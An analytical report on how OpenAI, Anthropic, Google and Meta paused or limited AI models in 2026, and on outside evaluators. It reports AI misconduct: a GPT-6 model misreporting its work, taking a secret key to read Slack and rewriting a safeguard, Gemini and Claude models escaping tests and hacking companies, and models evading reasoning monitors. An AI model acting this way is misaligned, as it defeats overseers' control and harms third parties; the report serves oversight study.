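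It isn't clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but press accounts attribute it to OpenAI as a whole. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designee would again have the final word. According to Zvi, chief executive Sam Altman described the decision on CNBC as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Zvi welcomed the decision and thought it was easy to skip a version when Astra had been out for less than a month.

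OpenAI planned to find the cause of the faults, do more reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, and build later GPT-6 models on the same base, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. By November, OpenAI was citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. The brake stopped one version, and releasing a later version presumably depends on it doing better on the same points.

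If OpenAI trains the next version on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a good score on those tests will be weak evidence that the model has become honest. For Astra, OpenAI says it wrote some of the alignment tests after training had finished and did not train the model on copies of the decoy experiment. The next version needs new tests for the same reason.

### Why one release stopped and the other narrowed

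Part of the explanation is that hacking ability and dishonesty need different remedies. OpenAI could restrict Astra's hacking skills to selected testers because most customers have no use for them. It could not restrict dishonesty this way, because a model that misreports its own work affects anyone who gives it a task.

But GPT-6 Astra overreached too, in rare cases. In one of the replayed staff tasks, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Without asking, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. In another, a safeguard blocked the release of unreviewed code, and Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for the same sort of overreach.

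The two decisions seem to differ because Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's tests of honesty and scope, while GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than Astra. A rule against releasing a model that does worse than its predecessor is easy to apply, and it stops a company from trading away good behaviour for speed or persistence. But it sets no minimum standard, so a model that ignored warnings in half of all tests would satisfy the rule because it improved on Sol.

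OpenAI also applied the rule selectively, because it released Astra even though Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI warns that if later models become harder to monitor in the same way, it will probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The warning is candid, but to work as a brake it would need a trigger, such as a level of monitorability below which OpenAI would not release a model.

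The source of the evidence may also have mattered. OpenAI's own researchers found the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The most troubling behaviour in GPT-6 Astra appeared in AISI's simulations, which were run with the safeguards off, and it was unclear whether the model recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI published those findings in the system card on the day it released the model. There are good reasons to give a result from normal testing more weight than one from an artificial scenario. Still, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while doubt about AISI's result remained, which its own framework allowed.

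## Anthropic's delay of its next model and its 14-day rule

In an essay by Amodei on 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying a model it hadn't started to train, whereas OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided to withhold it. Pretraining, planned for November, would begin in January at the earliest. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had put some releases on hold and limited its own staff's use of a frontier model. He introduced a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which its staff will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei describes these voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

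Anthropic had already halted some work in the summer. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organizations, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic posted on 31 August, reported that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks, for several weeks. These pauses are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim, also in August, that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

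### What Anthropic put on hold

Anthropic itself decided on all the November measures, but Amodei writes only that "we" decided, without saying who. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on plans to develop or deploy a model, so they probably made these. The table covers the other questions for each measure.

| Measure | Trigger | What lets work resume | What the public can check |
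|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model delayed | Anthropic raised its own safety and security standards | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, in January or later | A brief mention in its share prospectus |
| General release of new frontier models paused | Anthropic found its misuse classifiers too weak for more capable models | Better classifiers | Whether a new model comes out |
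| Full internal use of one frontier model delayed | Anthropic wanted more testing and stronger monitoring and controls | Anthropic judges the tests and controls sufficient | Almost nothing |
| New frontier model kept out of capabilities research | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | 14 days pass | Almost nothing |

Press reports sometimes confused the first two measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but they apply to pretraining. The pause on releases has no announced end date.

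It's also unclear which launches the pause affected. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The pause may have started after those launches, or it may cover only stronger models.

Anthropic had a lot of work to do before January. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal, and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. It is also improving its RL environments and pretraining data. Before using a significant new algorithm in training, it now assesses whether the algorithm would make a model less safe or harder to monitor. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from RL,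 pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

These moves reinforce a brake without being one themselves, since people who leave a pretraining team can't speed up pretraining. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and Amodei describes it as typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry.

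All the evidence for the delay comes from Anthropic. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside will see pretraining start either. The strongest evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. But the filing doesn't show that Anthropic could have started in November without the delay.

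Anthropic could make the 14-day rule easier to verify. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether a project counts as safety work, but according to Tech Trenches, he doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs used the new model. A system like OpenAI's Control Room, which registers every research job, could produce such a log.

The rule may also overlap with delays that would happen anyway. Anthropic has to clear a new model for internal use before even safety researchers can work with it. If the 14 days run from the end of training, the rule delays capabilities research by only four more days when clearance takes ten days, and adds no delay when clearance takes three weeks.

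### How a wait limits self-improvement

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then build their own. Parekh divides the process into three stages. In the first, people do the research with some help from AI. In the second, AI does most of the work while people supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor without people. He thinks the industry is in the second stage. Amodei says that models can't yet build successors without people but may soon be able to.

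METR, which worked inside Anthropic from August to October, found evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

A fixed wait sets a minimum time between one generation of models and the next. Suppose a model takes 60 days to develop, the work needs the previous model's help, and it stops completely during the wait. With a wait of *W* days, each generation takes 60 + *W* days, which gives 365 / (60 + *W*) generations a year.

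The wait matters more if development speeds up. Suppose each model halves the time needed to build the next, so that development takes 60 days, then 30, then 15, and so on. These times never add up to more than 120 days, so without a wait, the number of models would grow without limit within four months. This is a mathematical extreme, not a forecast, because experiments take time and chips are limited. With a wait, each turn takes at least *W* days, so there can be at most 365 / *W* turns a year.

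| Wait | Turns per year with 60-day development | Turns per year if half-speed work continues during the wait | Maximum turns per year if development becomes instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 6.1 | No limit |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 5.4 | 26.1 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The last column again assumes that all work stops during the wait. In the halving example, a developer would finish 18 models in the first year with a 14-day wait, 5 with a 60-day wait and 3 with a 90-day wait.

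Amodei wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. Under the table's assumptions, a 60-day wait would keep the loop from ever running faster than it does now. A 14-day wait would slow it by about a fifth at today's pace, but would let it run more than four times as fast as now if development sped up enough. So Anthropic's rule is more useful as a trial of the procedure than as a limit on speed. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

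Work will continue during the wait. Researchers can keep working with the previous model, or run experiments on models too small to advance the frontier. They can also use the new model for exempt work on security, alignment and safety, some of which will make later models more capable. For example, repairing a training task that rewards cheating can make a model more honest and better at the task.

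If all this work continues at a fraction *f* of the normal pace, researchers complete *fW* days' worth of development during a wait of *W* days. One turn then takes 60 + (1 − *f*)*W* days. At half speed, a 14-day wait delays the next model by seven days, and a 90-day wait delays it by 45. The fraction may be lower than half if each model is a much better researcher than the last, because work with the older model would then be much slower than work with the new one.

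Exempt work can also defeat the maximum in the last column. If the next model needed only five days of full-speed work, half-speed work would finish it in ten days, before a 14-day wait ended. The exemption is still worth having, since safety researchers need to study a model before others rely on it. But someone independent would have to check what they used the model for, and that check matters more as AI research gets faster.

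The wait also limits how often the loop repeats, but not how much progress is made each time. A developer could build fewer models and make each a larger advance. Under the proposed law, it could also make a series of small improvements, none significant enough to trigger the wait.

### OpenAI's thresholds and its proposed ceiling

Applying the 14-day rule requires a way to tell whether a model is significantly more capable. In November OpenAI proposed that developers share thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with this yardstick.

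To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the *N* tokens that actually appeared the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

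Perplexity is an attractive trigger because developers can measure it during pretraining, before a model has tools or can harm anyone. It also tends to improve smoothly, whereas tests of complete hacking tasks may show no progress until a model can suddenly do them.

Comparing models from different companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. A perplexity of 16 on tokens that average four characters is equivalent to a perplexity of 4 on tokens that average two, since both equal one bit of uncertainty per character (log₂ 16 = 4 bits over four characters, and log₂ 4 = 2 bits over two). A shared threshold would therefore need a common unit and test passages that no company had trained on, because a model is unusually good at predicting text it has already seen.

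A more serious problem is that perplexity misses much of what a model learns after pretraining. RL can make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A low perplexity also doesn't show which dangerous abilities a model has. So it makes sense to base thresholds partly on perplexity and partly on tests of particular abilities.

OpenAI's other proposal is to limit how capable AI can be relative to people, with the limit changing over time. Altman and Brockman make it in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's essay. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than lose control of it, and they ask every other frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that they do not specify a numerical threshold, a timeline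 or a body to enforce the limit.

A waiting period allows capability to rise indefinitely, as long as it rises slowly. A ceiling is potentially a much stronger brake because it could stop the rise. But OpenAI's version has no defined trigger yet. Someone would have to decide whether to compare a model with one expert, a large organization, or people who have their own AI tools, and which abilities count, since models already outperform people at some tasks. The ceiling also wouldn't restrain a developer that could raise it whenever one of its models came close.

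### Whether the delay costs Anthropic anything

Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei published his essay 11 days later, and the shares rose about 8% in early trading. Critics had already questioned his motives in September, when he first called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Karpf noted then that Anthropic was boasting to investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that one common reading of the September essay was that it was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO".

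The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic told investors about the delay before the listing, when the news could have hurt the share price, and warned them that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The rise on 30 November doesn't prove much, because, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, index funds had to buy the stock that day when MSCI, which compiles share indexes, added it. A delay to improve security can also be worthwhile even if it is good publicity.

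Anthropic also delayed Mythos for longer than this, from February to June. Amodei says the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

The commercial objection is stronger against the proposed law. An established company can afford government tests, an evaluator and a 90-day wait much more easily than a smaller one that has just reached the frontier. Amodei would exempt companies that are not at or near the frontier. That would protect most small developers, but not a new competitor just as it starts to threaten Anthropic.

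Another possibility is that Anthropic has only rescheduled its work. It hasn't promised to use less computing power while it waits, so the chips reserved for pretraining could run other research. Pretraining could then start in January with better algorithms than it would have had in November, which could make up some of the lost time.

Still, finishing the secure clusters before training a more capable model reduces the risk, even if the model is only six weeks late, because Anthropic can't recover weights once someone has stolen them. The staff moves could also make a lasting difference if people stay in their new jobs after January.

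A limit on the computing power companies use for AI research would deal with the rescheduling problem more directly. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to this but prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards, because that rewards companies for making their technology safer. His argument is good as long as somebody can tell whether the safeguards are adequate, which would be harder to check than a limit on computing power.

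### Rivals and the case for a full stop

If other companies continue, Anthropic's delay may change who leads without slowing the frontier much. Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. On those figures, six weeks would use up about 12% to 23% of the lead over China. The 14-day rule could eventually cause a longer delay because it applies to every new frontier model. At the assumed pace of 4.9 turns a year, the waits would add up to about ten weeks a year if no work were done during them.

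Amodei replies that good practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. This approach probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice. A company that copies a waiting period loses time to any rival that doesn't, and Amodei himself says voluntary commitments aren't enough, because one careless developer could endanger the public. That is a strong argument for a law, and it also means Anthropic's own wait can do little to reduce the overall risk until a law exists or other companies follow.

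OpenAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, paused some of its training in the summer, halted training of its most capable models for 11 days after the September breach, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It had its own reasons each time, so these decisions don't show that Anthropic's example influences rivals, but they make it less likely that Anthropic would fall far behind by waiting.

Others think slowing down is not enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab. If nobody knows how to control a far more capable model, waiting 14 or even 90 days only postpones the danger unless researchers solve the problem in that time.

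Amodei rejects a general stop for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. Zvi replies that the first reason mainly counts against a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he thinks he would notice in time if it couldn't.

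Zvi is right to separate whether a worldwide halt could be arranged from whether it would be the best outcome. The second question depends mostly on how likely developers are to succeed at building AI safely. The delay gives Anthropic more time to work on that, but it is not evidence that the company will succeed. Amodei writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". For that promise to work as a brake, he would have to say in advance what evidence would change his mind, and let someone outside the company judge whether it had appeared.

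## Google and Meta: review bodies at companies that kept releasing

While OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back some of their work in autumn 2026, Google released two frontier models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. For about the first two weeks of each release, Google limited access to selected outside cybersecurity specialists. Meta also delayed a model, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

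### How Google's alarms work

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has had a safety policy since May 2024. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April and was still the newest version the laboratory listed in late July.

Its main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Each describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm without safeguards. The five levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, the acceleration of AI research, and its full automation. Version 3.1 added two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons and the other covers stealth. A model reaches the stealth level if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google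 can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

The process runs as follows:

1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff run early-warning evaluations, which test for specific threats. They try to give the model the tools and computing power that its users might add. Later versions get a full assessment only if they have improved enough to undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.
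2. Staff compare the results with an alert threshold, set slightly below each critical level. It should catch a model whose successor might reach that level before the next round of tests.
3. If the model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist of tighter security and more safeguards.
4. If the model has reached a critical level, staff also write a safety case.
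5. An internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google's response plan may also include changing the alert threshold if a model reaches it but Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. The previous version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), suggested additional testing in that situation. Changing the threshold is reasonable if the test turns out to be too easy, but a company could also do it because it wants to release a model.

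### What the framework can stop

The firmest rule is that Google can't give outside users a model that has reached any of the thresholds until the internal body has accepted the remaining risk. For the thresholds on stealth and AI research, the rule also covers high-risk internal use, such as having the model build Google's security systems or automate AI research.

As an exception, Google can give a model to a few trusted testers without a full assessment, even if the model has reached a critical level, as long as the internal body finds the risk of that release acceptable.

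Training is much harder to stop. To keep developing a model, Google needs adequate security for the weights but not safeguards against misuse. The framework recommends a security standard for each of the five critical levels, but Google may accept weaker security if it judges that adequate, for example because it matches the protection of similar models. So the framework would stop training only if Google concluded that its own security was inadequate.

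The 2025 text introduced its conditions for accepting a risk with "for example". Google removed those words in version 3.1, so the conditions now read as requirements. However, Google describes its assessments as partly subjective and says that they balance safety with innovation.

### Who gives approval

Google DeepMind's framework leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk, 2026), a member of the research group GovAI welcomes the new lower thresholds but objects that the governance section doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

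Other documents fill part of the gap. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". It is probably the body that the framework has in mind for releases, although Google doesn't make the connection in the framework. Three councils work alongside it:

- The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research and projects against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Its chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. It also reviews safety assessments, as Google DeepMind (2025) noted in December of that year.
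- The AGI Safety Council studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, leads it. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as making recommendations.
- The AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Google says that the forum gives approval and that the two safety councils review or advise. The arrangement resembles OpenAI's, in which an advisory group makes recommendations and leadership decides, but OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive the final decision. Outsiders can't tell whose objection would be enough to stop a release at Google.

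### Argon and Carbon

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced Argon on 30 September. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google first gave it to trusted defenders in its Fairwind programme, and planned to extend it to paying customers before a wider release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. The defenders and Google's own teams received a version without the usual limits on hacking. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* lists four things that Google wanted to strengthen before a wider release:

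- defences against misuse
- resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads
- monitoring for misaligned behaviour
- sandboxes.

The wider release came about two weeks later. On 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety. The accompanying model card is 14 pages long and the safety report is 217, according to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

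In that report, Google writes that it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the lower threshold for stealth. The early warning for cyberattacks had worked as intended. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

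But the wording leaves it unclear which duties applied to Argon. The framework requires a safety case once a model has reached a critical level, and a model that may be "approaching" that level hasn't necessarily reached it. Anthropic's old policy would have treated such a model as having reached it. Google reports that it added safeguards in response, which matters most in practice, but the public can't tell whether it did so because the framework required it.

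The evidence for releasing Argon is also hard to assess. According to the model card, the results of attacks by testers "satisfied required launch thresholds". Zvi is not reassured by this, and complains that he often can't tell what the scores in the safety report mean. He also reports that Argon recognizes when it is being tested much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and that it can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. Overall, he considers the practical decisions at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable so far, but observes that none of the companies will commit to anything.

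Carbon followed on 28 October, again for selected defenders first. According to Google figures reported in Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), alerts about serious misaligned behaviour during coding work with Google's teams fell by almost 80% compared with Argon, and actions beyond the scope of a task fell by 26%. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over the same faults. Google's figures are relative, so without Argon's totals they do not show how many alerts Carbon still set off.

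Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, 13 days after the limited release (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). But users needed a Google AI Ultra subscription or paid developer access, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*.

Kavukcuoglu and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the releases, but it isn't clear who approved them. If Google followed the process it describes, the Launch Review forum did. It also isn't clear what evidence the forum required before letting either model out of the limited stage, or whether two weeks was a fixed period.

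### The three hacked companies

Google had an incident similar to the Hugging Face one. In a test in May 2026, Gemini models escaped their environment and hacked three companies. The Wall Street Journal reported this about four months later, in September, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Engadget doesn't explain the gap. Google may have taken some of that time to notice the hacks, since Anthropic found its own three break-ins only when it reviewed old test runs.

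Google's framework would not have required earlier publication. Google "aims" to inform governments when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but this does not cover an escape by a less capable model. This is a gap, because other developers could have checked their own test environments in June if they had known.

Google's plan to strengthen sandboxes and monitoring before releasing Argon more widely addresses the kind of failure that happened in May. The incident may well have influenced the plan, but Google's published reason for limiting access was that hackers might misuse Argon.

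### Meta's delay and the reasons for continuing

According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg disclosed in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Amodei had called for one days earlier.

The argument has some merit. A delay that responds to a known problem in one model is easier to justify than a general slowdown, and it ends when the developer fixes the problem. But this approach depends on each company finding its own problems and being willing to delay. Meta's policy, whose governance Stelling and colleagues rated poorly, offers limited assurance that Meta would do so. The argument also leaves out Amodei's worry that AI will speed up AI research across the industry, which isn't a fault in any single model.

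At the end of October, Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported a ranking that included Meta's newer Muse Wonder among other recent models. Muse Wonder may or may not be the model Meta had delayed.

Google justifies continuing partly on defensive grounds. Kavukcuoglu says Google trained Argon to find and repair software flaws and so equip defenders for "the new era of cyberattacks". He also says that with Carbon, Google's researchers and models are working to "advance capabilities faster, while strengthening our safeguards in tandem". The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Pichai promised to release the model "gradually + responsibly".

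One of Google's critical levels concerns AI that substantially accelerates AI progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though it adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated. Both statements can be true if the models help researchers without yet changing the overall pace. If that help keeps growing, Google will have to decide when it amounts to substantial acceleration, and a late decision would let it keep working under looser rules.

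### Whether a brake works when others continue

The timing of the Gemini 4 releases gives some evidence on whether one company's brake loses its effect when others carry on.

| Date in 2026 | Google's release | Brakes at OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Argon, for trusted defenders | OpenAI's 11-day halt on its most capable models, which ended the next day |
| About 14 October | Argon, wider release | OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra |
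| 28 October | Carbon, for selected defenders | OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic had disclosed its pretraining delay two days earlier |
| 10 November | Carbon, wider release | Anthropic was delaying pretraining |

Google also caught up with its competitors in this period. Engadget reported that Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Carbon then took first place on a revised version of the index with 59 points, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), though margins of one or two points don't mean much.

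The pauses did not necessarily cause this. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) describes a long gap at the top of Google's range before Argon, so Google had reason to release a strong model whatever its rivals did. Google must also have begun training Argon well before OpenAI's September halt. The pauses were also narrow. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's halt, and released new Fable and Mythos models at almost the same time as Google opened up Carbon.

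If the leading company delays its next model while its nearest rival keeps to schedule, the world gets a model of that ability later by the length of the delay or of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. A six-week delay therefore slows the frontier by six weeks if the company has a ten-week lead, by two weeks if it has a two-week lead, and not at all if it has no lead. If the index is a fair guide, the three companies had almost no lead over one another by November.

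Some brakes work regardless of what rivals do, though. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misreported its own work, and OpenAI's customers avoided that fault no matter what Google released. Anthropic's secure clusters protect its weights whether or not other companies build their own. Rivals' releases most weaken the brakes meant to keep an ability scarce. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking skills to selected testers, but Google's Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym without its guardrails, compared with Astra's 42.4%. Once Carbon was widely available, an attacker blocked by OpenAI's safeguards could try to get past Google's instead.

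Stelling and colleagues warned that a rival's release may also lower the standard for the next release. When Google judges the risk of a release, it may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, though there is no evidence that it relied on this for Argon or Carbon.

Developers have the least control over models they publish openly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, can stop serving its open-weight V4.1 Flash from its own computers or hold back a successor, but it cannot stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. The danger is limited for now because V4.1 Flash is less capable than the leading model, scoring 32 on the index that Carbon led with 59.

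## Outside evaluators and auditors inside the companies

Most of what the public knows about the brakes described so far comes from the companies that applied them. Outsiders with access to staff and internal systems could check those accounts, and in September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give them that access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. The assessors will see much that outside testers normally don't, but less than an employee can, and they have no power to stop a training run or a release.

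### Testing, observing and auditing

Outside evaluators test a model to confirm or add evidence to a developer's claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) opened its summary with a caution about its independence, because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

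An outside evaluator can't delay a release, even if it hasn't been able to finish its checks. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's defences against misuse for hacking, but the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final set-up, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the fix.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see how it trains, monitors and uses its models. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* includes an argument for this access. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly works toward goals its developer did not intend. A scheming model might behave well whenever it recognizes a test, so testing only the finished version could miss the problem. Training records give an assessor more evidence, including earlier versions of the model,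 its attempts at tasks, the rewards it received, and the developer's responses to warning signs.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) falls between these two roles. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models with METR, along with unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole, independently of any release. It then wrote private reports, and each company approved which of its unpublished facts could appear in the public report.

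An auditor checks whether a company has followed stated rules. Anthropic's policy provides for a limited audit, the roughly annual check of its procedures. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026 with a more ambitious model. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's founding framework defines four levels of assurance, from the lowest, an audit over a limited period, to the highest, continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

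Money is a problem for all three roles. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to models, according to its *Featured Research*. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Most organizations can't count on donations of that size. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva, 2026).

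| | Evaluator | Embedded evaluator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | A model | Training, monitoring and internal use | Compliance with stated rules |
| Who pays | Donors, a government or the developer | Donors or the developer | Usually the company under audit |
| Who chooses | Usually the developer | The developer | The company, within any limits set by law |
| What the outsider may publish | What the developer's agreement allows | Findings, after the developer's redactions | What the contract or law provides |
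| Power to stop work | None | None | None, unless a contract or law attaches one |

Anthropic partly departs from the usual way of choosing outside reviewers. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports, so executives can't simply pick someone friendly to the company.

### The September pledges

In his 12 September essay calling for slower development, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". This is a demanding standard, because an employee can read colleagues' messages, ask anyone in the building a question, and follow a lead from one project into another.

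Anthropic had worked closely with METR before the pledge. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise from March in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of sabotage risk and, in September, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

Anthropic has come closest to keeping the pledge with METR's work inside the company from August to October, which produced the estimate of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. An NPR report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), says a recent report on AI speeding up Anthropic's model development has raised concern about recursive self-improvement. This is a good example of what outside access can achieve, because a company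 is unlikely to volunteer such a finding in a form that alarms people.

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* suggests that OpenAI was the first company to embed outside evaluators. That is doubtful because METR spent months inside Anthropic, although OpenAI may have been the first to sign agreements with several assessors at once.

METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one on misalignment and one on automated research. It published the first review on 20 October, at least seven weeks after the report, and the second on 5 November, at least nine weeks after. Reviews this slow can improve the next report, but they come too late to affect most decisions about the models in the current one.

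### What Apollo may examine and publish

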